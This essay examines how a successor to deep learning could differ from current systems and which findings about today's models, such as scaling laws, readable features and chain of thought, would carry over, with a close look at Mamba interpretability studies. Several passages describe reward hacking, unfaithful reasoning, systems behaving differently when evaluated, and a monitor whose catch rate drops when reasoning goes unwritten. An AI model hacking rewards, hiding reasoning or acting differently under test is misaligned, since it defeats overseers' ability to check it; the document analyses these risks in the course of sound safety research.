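# How a successor to deep learning could differ from it, and which findings about today's models would survive

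## What today's systems are made of and what a successor could change

Deep learning is a family of methods for building computer programs that learn from examples. The program is a neural network, in effect a very large arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers until the formula's output is good. The leading AI systems of 2026 all use deep learning, including the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

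Researchers learned most of what they know about how advanced AI behaves by studying today's systems. They have found, for example, that language models learn human concepts from human writing, and that many models work through hard problems in writing before they answer. People use such findings as evidence about systems that nobody has built yet. A finding is good evidence about those systems only to the extent that they resemble today's in whatever respect produced it.

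A successor to deep learning is any way of building frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day) that replaces at least one of six parts of today's approach: the architecture, the training objective, the data source, the learning algorithm, the hardware, or the combination of components into a working system. Making an ordinary chatbot involves all six. A successor could still use neural networks.

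### How a frontier model is made

In the late 1950s, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an early ancestor of today's networks. The news outlet Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, describes it as an algorithm that adjusts the relative strength of its units' connections, called weights, with experience. Each unit in a modern network multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. Modern language models have billions to trillions of weights, according to Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*.

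The architecture is the fixed plan that determines which numbers feed into which. Ordinary training changes the weights but not the plan. Nearly all chatbots use the transformer, an architecture from 2017. Its central operation, attention, scores how strongly each pair of words in a passage is related, according to the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter.

A new network starts with random weights and produces gibberish. In pretraining, engineers cut an enormous body of human writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a run of tokens and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, $L = -\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave the token that did come next. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

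To lower the penalty, the program needs to know which way to turn each weight. The gradient supplies this. For every weight, it gives the rate at which the penalty would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a small step the other way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The program repeats this update over the whole body of text. Backpropagation, which passes the error backwards through the network, makes it practical to compute so many gradients.

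Pretraining produces a program that continues text. To turn it into a useful assistant, developers then apply reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and gradient descent changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward usually comes from a second network trained on people's choices between answers. In 2025 it became standard to add a stage in which a program checks the result, such as whether a sum is correct or code passes its tests. Models trained this way came to write long intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, in which they break a problem into steps and go back over failed attempts.

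Reinforcement learning keeps the architecture, the learning algorithm and usually the hardware of pretraining. It changes the objective from predictive accuracy to reward, and the source of much of the data from human writing to the model's own answers. So two of the six dimensions already change partway through training a single chatbot.

Researchers disagree about how much each stage contributes. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works from neuroscience, stated his view in the title of a 2026 post, *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. One reader replied with a weaker claim, that models get most of their basic concepts from pretraining and reinforcement learning then shapes them to varying degrees. The dispute matters for findings about present models because a habit learned from human text would respond differently to a change of method than one learned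 from reward.

Before releasing a model, the developer usually freezes its weights and places it in a harness, the software that manages the model's context, tools, memory and retries. The harness assembles the text that the model receives. When the model's output contains a request to search the web or run a program, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. Repeating this loop enough times lets a text predictor do long stretches of work on a computer.

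### Six things that can change

| Dimension | What it covers | In a current chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The fixed plan of computation whose weights training sets | Transformer |
| Training objective | The quantity that training pushes up or down | Accuracy of next-token prediction, then reward |
| Data source | The origin of the training examples | Human writing, then the model's own scored answers |
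| Learning algorithm | The rule that turns a score into changes of the weights | Gradient descent, with gradients from backpropagation |
| Hardware substrate | The physical device on which learning and use take place | Graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar digital chips |
| Combination of components | The way models, tools, memories and control programs jointly produce the output | One main model in a harness with tools |

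Working systems already differ from the chatbot on every row of the table. Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer, reads text in order and compresses it into a running state of fixed size. It is related to the recurrent networks that transformers displaced, and The Transmitter reports that the field is re-examining such designs, partly because transformers use so much energy. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is a transformer that learned from human text by gradient descent, but it had a different objective, which was to fill in words that the training program had hidden in the middle of a passage.

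For the data source, the clearest case comes from the board game Go. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, recall that DeepMind's program AlphaGo first reached superhuman strength after training on human games, and that later versions did so purely by playing against themselves. (DeepMind also simplified the network between versions, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

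Researchers at OpenAI replaced the learning algorithm in 2017, when they trained networks to play Atari video games with an evolutionary method instead of backpropagation. They made many randomly altered copies of the weights, scored each copy on the game, and moved the weights towards the alterations that scored well. Intel's research chip Loihi changes the hardware. Unlike a GPU, it has circuits that imitate neurons exchanging brief pulses. A coding agent can differ from a chatbot only in the last row, with the same frozen model placed in a harness that gives it access to files and a way to run tests.

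An engineer can change one row and leave the others alone, but in practice several tend to change together. The essay *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* describes research on small recurrent models that must update their weights as they go, from one input at a time, without the usual way of passing errors back through earlier steps. That changes both the architecture and the learning algorithm, and the weights are no longer frozen at release. Transformer's overview presents three alternatives to the same incumbent: world models, which learn to predict how an environment will develop; pure reinforcement learning; and neurosymbolic AI, which joins networks to explicit rules. Pure reinforcement learning mainly changes the objective and the data, while a neurosymbolic system could keep both and change what the network is attached to.

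### How wide is a paradigm?

Debates about the future of AI usually focus on whether there will be a new "paradigm", rather than on which parts of today's systems would change. Some people use that word much more broadly than others.

DeepMind's definition of the current paradigm is among the widest. Shah and colleagues define it as a suite of approaches that rest on three ideas: scaling up computation and data, using learning and search to turn those into capabilities, and making the process more efficient through algorithmic innovations. A language model with a recurrent architecture would still fit this definition. So would many compound systems, since the definition explicitly includes tool use and agents that developers build around models.

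Samuel Albanie, a co-author who worked mostly on the paper's assumptions, confirmed that this one is broad in Daniel Filan's interview *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach*. He said that dropping transformers would not break the assumption. He sees the transformer as a natural continuation of the convolutional networks used in image recognition, with fewer built-in presumptions about the data. He said that even evolutionary search would in some sense fit. When Filan pressed him for an approach that would not fit, he suggested uploaded human brains, or logical expert systems that made no real use of learning or search, and said that good examples were hard to find.

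The same paper's extended abstract sets a narrower boundary, limiting the plan to capabilities that foundation models (large models with broad training) acquire through gradient descent. An evolutionary method would therefore count as part of the current paradigm but fall outside the plan's stated focus. Filan noted that a more specific assumption is harder to believe but justifies more research directions. Albanie agreed, and called this one of the looser assumptions in the plan. Because it rules out little, the assumption is safer but less informative.

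In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Byrnes uses "LLM" for a large class that already includes images, later training stages, tools and harnesses. He expects superintelligence to come from outside that class, through "a very different learning algorithm" like the human brain's. As a precedent, he cites the gap between transformers and LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network, whose predictive performance followed different curves in a 2020 study of scaling. Byrnes thinks a new learning algorithm would make today's curves of performance against computation irrelevant. He doesn't claim that the new system would lie beyond machine learning, but he disputes the word "just" in the objection that it would be "just" another flavour of machine learning.

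*Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* makes a similar distinction. It assumes, for the sake of argument, that the missing ingredient is something like an algorithm that infers probabilistic programs, which is much further from today's systems than another network architecture would be.

Two informed people could agree on every technical fact about Byrnes's system and still disagree about whether it marked a shift from DeepMind's paradigm. The system learns, and Albanie gave learning a central place. But Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming GPU would be enough to train it. If so, scaling computation would matter far less than DeepMind's definition implies.

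In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asks which common ancestor artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, will share with language models. This is a better question than whether AGI will need a new paradigm. Alexander arranges the landmarks that led to current models as an evolutionary tree: neural networks in the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, RLHF and chatbots in 2022, and chain of thought in 2024. Two chatbots share a recent common ancestor, while a chatbot and another descendant of the multi-layer perceptron may share only a remote one. He thinks AGI will very likely descend from neural networks, because the human brain is one. On his reading, the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun would have AGI's branch split off after deep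 learning but before language models, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning with something else.

This is progress because it turns a yes-or-no question into one of degree. But a tree has only one measure of distance, and the landmarks on this one are changes along different dimensions. The transformer is an architecture, while RLHF introduced a new objective. Suppose a developer kept the transformer but trained it entirely in simulated worlds, with no human text. On Alexander's tree, the result would branch off from today's chatbots quite late, but it would lack whatever chatbots owe to human writing.

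In a reply to Byrnes, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that developers might combine an early version of a new paradigm with language models, making the transition from today's systems more or less continuous. Byrnes doubted that the combination would help, because he expects imitation to hinder a brain-like learner. But if Greenblatt is right, the first successor might be part language model, and findings about language models would apply to that part.

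### What a shift would do to present plans

DeepMind's plan, by Shah and colleagues, depends on the explicit assumption that the current paradigm will remain the dominant way of raising AI capabilities for the foreseeable future. They name two ways this assumption could prove false. Progress under the current paradigm could slow to a crawl before AI can do severe harm, or a new paradigm could replace it.

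One argument against the prediction that progress in deep learning will stall is that growth in computation, data and algorithmic efficiency drove past gains, can plausibly continue for about five years, and is likely to keep producing more capable systems. The computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024. Arguments against a new paradigm replacing deep learning include the money and expertise already committed to deep learning, the weak incentive to fund alternatives while it keeps improving, and the lack of mature rivals.

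The case against a new paradigm applies to an outsider replacing deep learning entirely. It gives much less reason to expect each of the six dimensions to stay the same, because an established developer could change its training objective or data source with the same staff, money and chips that are supposed to protect it from outsiders.

The two objections would also have very different consequences for DeepMind's research. If progress stalls, much of the research loses relevance, but so does much of the danger it addresses, and Shah and colleagues expect their approach to fail fairly gracefully. If a new paradigm arrives, they concede that many of their plans "will no longer be appropriate" and that they would have to reconsider the approach fundamentally. This concession doesn't identify which plans would still apply.

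Other parts of the paper make some of that sorting possible, and they show that some of DeepMind's assumptions could fail within the current paradigm. Its defence against misuse assumes that dangerous capabilities will arise in frontier models from centralised developers. If they arose instead from several interacting components, each easy to reproduce, safeguards on one component would fail because an attacker could rebuild it without them. DeepMind also sets aside goal drift, the possibility that a system's aims change as it reasons its way to new concepts. It does so in part because present architectures give up some capacity for long sequential reasoning in exchange for fast parallel training, so sufficiently powerful reasoning may require significant architectural innovation. A new architecture could bring the risk back without being a paradigm shift as DeepMind defines it.

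The same problem came up in Filan's interview with Albanie. Filan described a system that reasons by the rules of probability and improves with more computation, and suggested that it would not break the assumption. Albanie replied that parts of the plan would still need heavy revision because they assume a particular way of training models. Filan then pointed out that much research on overseeing AI began in a probabilistic framework like this one, and Albanie largely agreed. So even for this one hypothetical system, some parts of the plan might carry over and others would need rebuilding.

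For these reasons, whether deep learning will be replaced is too coarse a question for judging what present findings imply about future systems. Even if it is not replaced, a new architecture could bring back goal drift, or a compound system could defeat safeguards on a single model. Some safeguards could also remain useful after a replacement. DeepMind's second line of defence, for example, treats the AI as an untrusted insider and borrows access controls from computer security. A database password can be withheld from a system whether its abilities came from gradient descent, evolution or hand-written rules. A more capable system might still find a way in, but its paradigm alone does not determine how capable it is.

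## How to judge whether a finding carries over

The simplest way to apply a finding about today's models to a successor is to assume that it holds until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this simple induction in *Across the Boundaries*, his 2008 book on how scientists carry results from one population to another. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott points out that, oddly, the inference is easier to justify when people know less about the two populations, because they can name fewer differences. We know very little about a successor that nobody has built, so simple induction would be especially easy to justify in that case.

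A more careful procedure has five steps:

1. State the finding exactly, including what researchers measured and in which systems.
2. Name what produces it.
3. Mark which of those causes the successor changes.
4. Look for a swap experiment, which changes one dimension (the architecture, say), holds the rest fixed and measures whether the finding persists.
5. Give a verdict.

A finding about today's models is intact if the successor leaves its cause untouched. It needs to be re-measured if the cause remains but the size of the effect may differ, and it is undercut if the cause is gone. An undercut finding could still be true of the successor for another reason, but the evidence from today's models no longer supports it.

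### Moving a result between populations

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when the result of an experiment in one population also holds in another, a property they call transportability. In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure a treatment's effect in each age group. They want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, nobody needs to run a second trial. The researchers can average the Los Angeles effects using New York's mix of ages:

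$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

Here $x$ is the treatment, $y$ the outcome and $z$ the age group, and the asterisk marks New York. $do(x)$ means the experimenters set the treatment rather than letting people choose it.

The formula holds only if people of the same age respond alike in both populations. Pearl and Bareinboim make such assumptions visible with a selection diagram. This is an ordinary causal diagram, with arrows from causes to effects, plus a marker pointing at every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. In this example a marker points at age and none points at the outcome, and the missing marker expresses the assumption. An analyst who knows nothing about the new population has to mark every variable, and then nothing carries over. Simple induction does the reverse and assumes that a finding carries over unless there is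 a reason to doubt it.

The position of the markers determines what the analyst may do. If the cities differ only in how readily people seek treatment, the result transfers unchanged, because the trial assigned treatment at random. If they differ in age, the result transfers after re-weighting. If a marker points directly at the outcome, no re-weighting of the old trial will recover the effect in the new city. These three cases correspond roughly to findings that are intact, to be re-measured and undercut.

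Re-weighting corrects only for differences in how common a condition is. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, notes that populations can also differ in how strongly a cause acts, or in whether the causal path exists. Extra teaching might raise students' results in one place and lower them in another, where classmates stigmatise anyone who needs it. Knowing how many students receive it in each place would not correct the prediction.

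### Tracing the mechanism

To draw a selection diagram, a researcher has to know which mechanisms might differ, and that can be hard to find out. Steel calls this difficulty the extrapolator's circle. For example, to show that rats are a good stand-in for humans, a scientist seems to need to know already how humans respond, which would make the rat study unnecessary.

Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers first learn each step of the mechanism in rats. They then compare rats and humans only at the steps where the two are most likely to differ, preferably at a late step that the whole effect must pass through. If a change at the start still reaches that late step in humans, any differences in between did not block it.

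His main case is aflatoxin, a poison from mould. It causes liver cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too, and a trial on humans would have been unethical. So researchers compared how the three species process the poison. As Trott recounts, mice detoxify it very effectively at a late stage of metabolism, while rats and humans do not. This made rats the better guide to humans, and nobody had to trace every step from the poison to cancer in humans.

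Russo's *Comparative process tracing* (2009) explains Steel's central theorem as showing that a cause has a positive effect in the new population, provided that the mechanism is undisrupted in at least some of its members. The theorem doesn't give the size of the effect. Process tracing can therefore help show whether a finding is undercut, and the transport formula can estimate its new size if it isn't.

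Khosrowi raises a more serious problem for anyone thinking about future AI. Predicting the effect of something nobody has tried is harder than explaining cancers that have already occurred, as the aflatoxin researchers did. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one region, and officials want to know whether they would do so in another. People there might use the nets for fishing. If nobody has handed out nets there before, the region's statistics can't show how people would use them.

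An unbuilt successor presents the same problem, but Khosrowi suggests a partial remedy, which is to test parts of the mechanism separately. Officials could try the insecticide on local mosquitoes before distributing any nets. In AI, a swap experiment on a small model can test one step of the mechanism before anyone builds the large system. Engineers also have an advantage over the officials, because they know some of the causes in advance from choosing the successor's objective and training data. But they don't choose what the network learns internally, so the circle is much harder to escape for findings about that.

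### A worked example

Suppose a monitor, a program that checks a model's work, catches 90% of faults when the model writes out its reasoning and 40% when it does not. (These numbers and the ones below are invented.) Today's model writes out its reasoning in 95% of faulty cases. A successor does more of its reasoning internally and writes it out in only 20%.

The monitor's overall catch rate is the average of the two rates, weighted by how often each situation arises:

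$$\text{today: } 0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.875$$

$$\text{successor: } 0.20 \times 0.90 + 0.80 \times 0.40 = 0.50$$

This is the transport formula with written reasoning in place of age. The catch rate falls from 87.5% to 50% even though the monitor is exactly as good as before in each situation, so the finding needs to be re-measured.

The figure of 50% depends on both conditional rates holding in the successor, and one of them is based on little evidence. If testers examined 1,000 faults in today's model, only 50 came without written reasoning, and the monitor caught 20 of those. Sampling error alone means the true catch rate for such faults could be between about 26% and 54%, which would put the successor's overall rate between about 39% and 61%. This uncertainty hardly affected the overall rate for today's model, because so few of its faults came without written reasoning.

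The formula also assumes that the monitor does not affect how often the model writes out its reasoning. If developers penalise the successor whenever the monitor flags something, training might teach it to do so less often, and they would have to measure how often it does with the monitor in use. Pearl and Bareinboim describe a similar problem in medicine, where a trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease and companies quickly start selling products that lower it. The relationship between treatment and cholesterol that the trial measured then no longer describes the population.

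### Seven findings to test

People who argue about future AI often rely on a small number of findings about present models. Seven of these findings make good test cases because their likely causes lie in different parts of today's approach.

Scaling laws describe how a model's error falls as developers add computation, data or weights. Over a wide range, the penalty for poor next-token prediction roughly follows $L(C) = L_\infty + aC^{-b}$, where $C$ is training computation and $L_\infty$, $a$ and $b$ are constants that researchers fit to results. The smoothness of the curve and the values of its constants are separate findings, because a new architecture could change every constant and still leave the curve smooth.

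Readable internal features are directions or units in a network's activity that stand for one recognisable property, such as a passage being in French. Researchers have found many in today's models and can sometimes change a model's output by adjusting them. The structure of the data, the architecture and the learning algorithm could each be part of why these features form.

A chain of thought is readable if a person can use it to follow, at least partly, how the model reaches its answer, but it isn't a complete record. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) cites experiments in which models used an obvious shortcut, such as the right answer always having been "A", and gave plausible reasons that didn't mention it. The reasoning is plausibly in ordinary language because models are trained on human text. Models may need to write out their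 reasoning because a network can work out only a limited amount before it produces the next token.

Today's chatbots also have a human-like, helpful character. They answer much as a courteous, well-informed person would, even on subjects their later training didn't cover. A plausible explanation is that the models learn many characters from human writing, and reinforcement learning from human feedback then selects one.

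Reward hacking means scoring well on the measured objective in a way its designers did not intend. Ngo and colleagues describe a program that human judges rewarded for grasping a ball with a claw. It learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, so it only appeared to be holding the ball. This happens because what the reward measures differs from what people want, and training pushes the reward up.

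Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gets them wrong. For example, small changes to a photo's pixels can make an image classifier name the wrong animal. Attackers often use the network's gradients to find these changes. This makes a swap experiment easy to misread, because a system without usable gradients may resist gradient-based attacks but still be vulnerable to others.

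Developers use pre-release tests to predict how a model will behave in use. This works best when the weights stay frozen after testing, so that people use the same model the developers tested. Ngo and colleagues make this simplifying assumption when they treat training and deployment as separate phases. For the prediction to hold, test conditions must also resemble real use, and the model must not behave differently when it can detect a test.

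### Whether present models are evidence at all

Thane Ruthenis rejects most inferences from today's models to AGI. In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, an essay from December 2023, he argued that people use the word "AI" for two different classes of system. The older arguments about catastrophe concern systems that model the world and plan in it as humans do, but with inhuman values and processing power. The newer, more reassuring findings concern whatever current training methods produce. Ruthenis thinks that studying language models to learn how an AGI would think could be a mistake, much like studying the hand-written opponents in a video game from around 2000 to learn what happens inside a language model.

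He did not dispute the reassuring findings. He thought developers could scale language models up a thousandfold without world-ending accidents, as long as they kept the training setup of the time. But in his view the limits that made the models safe also stopped them from being generally capable, so removing the limits would remove the safety. He worried about a researcher who rightly concludes that language models are safe, later makes a small architectural change, and fails to notice that the conclusion depended on the part that changed. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, had warned more generally that techniques that work today but fail on more powerful systems could create a false sense of security.

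Developers have since added reinforcement learning on checkable results to that setup. By his own reasoning, the reassuring findings therefore need to be checked again, even for direct descendants of the models he had in mind.

One commenter replied that "nearly no data" was overstated. The commenter argued that careful experiments on models that researchers deliberately give a harmful trait could provide significant evidence, and might be more useful than observing ChatGPT. The commenter would have accepted the narrower claim that the absence of catastrophic behaviour in ordinary chatbots is weak evidence about much more powerful systems.

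The same commenter gave about a 15% chance that AI will be able to automate research and development while still unable to do serious planning in a single pass through the network. Such a system would have to plan in written language, where people might be able to read it. Another reader put the chance much higher, because developers have an incentive to use architectures they can train in parallel, which can do only limited reasoning in one pass. That reader added that the same limit applies to Mamba, which is not a transformer. If so, one likely cause of readable reasoning would survive at least a switch from transformers to Mamba.

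Ruthenis conceded that his title was not the most accurate. He also accepted that current training methods provide some evidence about the effects of optimisation pressure and the biases of gradient descent. But he maintained his main claim, that there is little evidence that an AGI's internal computation would have the same limits as that of today's models.

Ruthenis's own argument also extrapolates, since it takes humans as the model for AGI. One critic objected that someone could just as well start from the fact that humans tend to care about other humans, and would reach a very different conclusion. The critic considers an analogy useful only if the same causal mechanism produces the outcome in both cases. This is the right test, and it gives different results for different findings. Reward hacking comes from optimising a flawed measure, and Ruthenis agrees that present models can teach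 something about optimisation, so "nearly no data" is too strong for that finding. The phrase is a fair warning about secret planning, because if today's models cannot plan in secret, the reason probably lies in how much reasoning fits into one pass, which a new architecture could change directly.

Ngo and colleagues avoid much of the dispute by making their argument conditional. They say that AGI systems could learn to deceive people and seek power "if trained like today's most capable models", by which they mean that a single large network is pretrained and then trained with RLHF on many computer-based tasks, with all training finished before deployment. They expect a similar analysis to apply to some related methods, including reinforcement learning that plans with a learned model of its environment, but the paper doesn't analyze them.

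Someone with a particular successor in mind can check it against each of these conditions. If the successor fails one, the argument as written does not cover it, but the conclusion might still hold. For example, the paper's setup uses human feedback, but the paper also reports that many systems trained on hand-coded rewards learn to hack them. Removing human feedback would therefore not remove the cause of reward hacking.

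### Common errors

Pearl and Bareinboim give a variant of that example that shows how easy it is to name the wrong cause. In it, the Los Angeles researchers record language skill instead of age. Skill doesn't affect how people respond to the treatment, but it is correlated with age, which does. If New Yorkers acquire language skills earlier in life, they will tend to be younger than people in Los Angeles with the same skill, so re-weighting the results by skill gives the wrong answer.

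The invented monitor could fail in the same way. Today's model might leave out its reasoning mainly on easy problems, where faults are simple to spot. If the successor leaves it out on hard problems as well, the 40% rate no longer applies, because it depended on the problems being easy. We could make a similar mistake about readable features by crediting human writing for a network's human concepts. Ngo and colleagues note that the game-playing program AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, acquired human chess concepts such as king safety.

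Another error is to change two things at once. Suppose a laboratory compares a transformer trained on text with a recurrent network trained in simulation and finds fewer readable features in the recurrent network. The architecture or the data could be responsible. Training each architecture on each kind of data, four runs in all, would separate the two effects and show whether one depends on the other.

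Outside the laboratory, one change often causes others. Trott retells Steel's example of an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Landowners now had to harvest quickly, so they rented machines instead of hiring labourers. Poorer villagers' wages fell, and the customs by which rich farmers had secured their help weakened. A successor's new architecture could similarly lead developers to change the training data or the harness, so a swap experiment that isolates the architecture may miss part of what happens in practice.

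Similar outputs also do not establish similar internals. Russo objected to Steel that different mechanisms can produce the same probability distribution, and even networks with identical outputs can differ inside. A successor that matches today's models on every benchmark might therefore have none of the features that researchers have learned to read. Similar outputs can mislead testers too. Ngo and colleagues cite an experiment in which digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and mutate, evolved to recognise an evaluation. The organisms stopped their unwanted behaviour during the evaluation and resumed it afterwards.

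## A different architecture

*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) reports that two recurrent designs, Mamba and RWKV, predict text about as well as transformers of the same size. They could still work differently inside, so several groups have studied their internals to see which findings about transformers also hold for them.

### How information moves from step to step

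A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers that each add something to it. At every layer, attention takes relevant information from the vectors that earlier positions produced one layer below and mixes it into the current position's vector. The model keeps those earlier vectors, so its memory grows with the length of the passage. Information moves only forwards to later positions and upwards to higher layers. The result at the top of the stack can return to the bottom only as a token that the model picks and then takes as its next input.

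A recurrent network, or a state-space model such as Mamba, instead revises a state of fixed size with each token. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, write the update inside one Mamba layer as

$$h_i = F_a(c_i) \circ h_{i-1} + F_b(c_i)$$

Here $h_i$ is the state after token $i$, and $c_i$ is the layer's processed version of that token and the few before it. $F_a$ sets how much of each number in the old state to keep, $F_b$ sets what to add, and $\circ$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Because the layer only scales the old state and adds to it, a computer can combine the updates in groups rather than one at a time, and so train on all positions in a passage in parallel. Older recurrent networks such as LSTMs put the old state through a more complicated function at every token, so they have to process positions one after another during training.

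In a transformer, information from the last layer can return to the first only through the chosen token. A latent-reasoning model widens this route by feeding the last layer's vector straight back in as the next input, without choosing a token. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while a vector of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, although a network would probably use only a fraction of that. The model's layers can be ordinary transformer layers.

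### Readable features in recurrent models

Paulo and colleagues applied three methods developed on transformers to recurrent models. One was steering, in which they averaged a model's internal activity over answers that display some behaviour, such as sycophancy, subtracted the average over answers that don't, and added the difference to the model's activity as it ran. Their fairest comparison was between Mamba and BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same dataset. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and it hardly affected sycophancy in either. Among larger models, steering had smaller but steadier effects on RWKV than on the transformer Llama 2, but this comparison is harder to interpret because those models were also trained on different data.

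Paulo and colleagues also tried the tuned lens, a simple transformation, fitted separately for each layer, that converts the layer's activity into a guess at the next token. The guesses improve from layer to layer in transformers, and they did so in the recurrent models too. The researchers attribute this to the fact that each layer in both kinds of model adds an update to a running vector. The tuned lens could fail on a successor without a running vector, whether or not that successor was recurrent.

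Their last experiment is the most relevant to safety. They trained Mamba to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and wrongly when "Bob" did. They then fitted probes, which are simple linear classifiers, to the model's activity on easy "Alice" questions. On hard "Bob" questions, where the model's output was wrong, the probes could still pick out the right answers, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. BTLM gave similar results.

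These experiments show that the same tools work on both architectures, but not that they find the same features. Wang and colleagues tested whether the features match by comparing a Mamba model with 130 million weights to Pythia, a transformer with 160 million weights that uses the same tokens and learned from the same text. They trained sparse autoencoders on each model. These are small extra networks that rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They then ran both models on a million tokens and, for each Pythia feature, found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly.

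The average best correlation was 0.74. On its own this number means little, because searching some 590,000 Mamba features will usually turn up a decent match. But Wang and colleagues also measured two useful baselines. A second Pythia, trained from a different random start, matched the first at only 0.76, and a second set of autoencoders trained on the same Pythia reached only 0.81. So most of the mismatch between Pythia and Mamba seems to come from the randomness of training and from the autoencoders, and very little from the architecture. The comparison slightly favours Mamba, which has twice as many layers as the second Pythia and so offered twice as many candidate matches. Individual neurons in Pythia and Mamba showed almost no correspondence.

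The closest matches were mostly simple features, such as one that responds to a single word or punctuation mark. These need the least learning, since the word or mark is already in the input. Features for more abstract themes, which presumably include those that matter most for safety, typically correlated at between 0.3 and 0.8. Comparing the two Pythia models showed the same decline, so changing the architecture didn't cause it.

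Mamba also had its own version of the induction circuit, which transformers use to complete repeated patterns. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text, the circuit predicts B after the next A. But Mamba often writes information about a token into its state one position late, so anyone who assumed the transformer's layout would look for that information in the wrong place.

Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report a more dramatic result from Mamba and a smaller Pythia, with 99.98% of Mamba's features "aligned" with a Pythia feature. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds. They scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. The best matches for Mamba's features scored between 0.23 and 0.41, and they derived the cut-off for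 "aligned", 0.35, from that range. They also had no baseline for unrelated features. Two unrelated features that are each active on 57% of tokens would score about 0.40. Good sparse features should be active far less often than that, but without a baseline it is hard to tell how much of the alignment is chance.

The Pythia dictionary also had more features than the Mamba one, 32,768 against 12,288. The larger dictionary gives each Mamba feature more chances of a match, and the smaller one may force unrelated things to share a feature, which is the effect that Nagaraj and colleagues attribute to Mamba's architecture. One Mamba feature was active on slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12" and some capital letters in Spanish, while its closest Pythia counterpart was active only on the line break after a time in a table. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that Mamba's fixed-size state caused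 this mixture, because it consistently involves formatting. That is a reasonable guess, but it rests on one pair of features, and they acknowledge that the comparison needs dictionaries of equal relative size. Their paper adds little to the case that Wang and colleagues had already made.

Changes within the transformer family can also cause problems for interpretability methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, discusses mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small subnetworks. Many leading models already use this design. Researchers commonly study what a piece of internal activity does by replacing it and watching the output. In a mixture-of-experts model, the replacement can also change which subnetworks the later layers use, and the two effects are hard to separate. The survey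 adds that methods built around a predicted next token don't apply directly to diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Mamba and Pythia might have similar features because the structure is in the text, and any good enough learner will pick it up. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a strong version of this idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. This would happen whatever their architecture or data, even if some models were trained on text and others on images. If this is right, any capable successor's internals would resemble those of today's models. The hypothesis is probably the best general reason to expect findings about features to last.

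Testing it requires a way to compare networks that have no units in common. Researchers give both networks the same inputs and compare how each one arranges them. A popular measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses the whole arrangement at once. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the two networks' activity, with one row per input and the average subtracted from each column. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

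where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall size. Since the formula squares everything, a handful of very large activations can decide the score.

Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores distances. For each input $i$, let $P_i$ be the list of its $k$ closest inputs in the first network and $Q_i$ the same list in the second. The score counts the inputs that appear on both lists, adds up the counts for all $n$ inputs, and divides by the largest total possible:

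$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_i |P_i \cap Q_i|}{nk}$$

If the networks agree on 4 of every 10 neighbours, the score is 0.4. A high score means the networks group the same things together, but they could still place the groups very differently.

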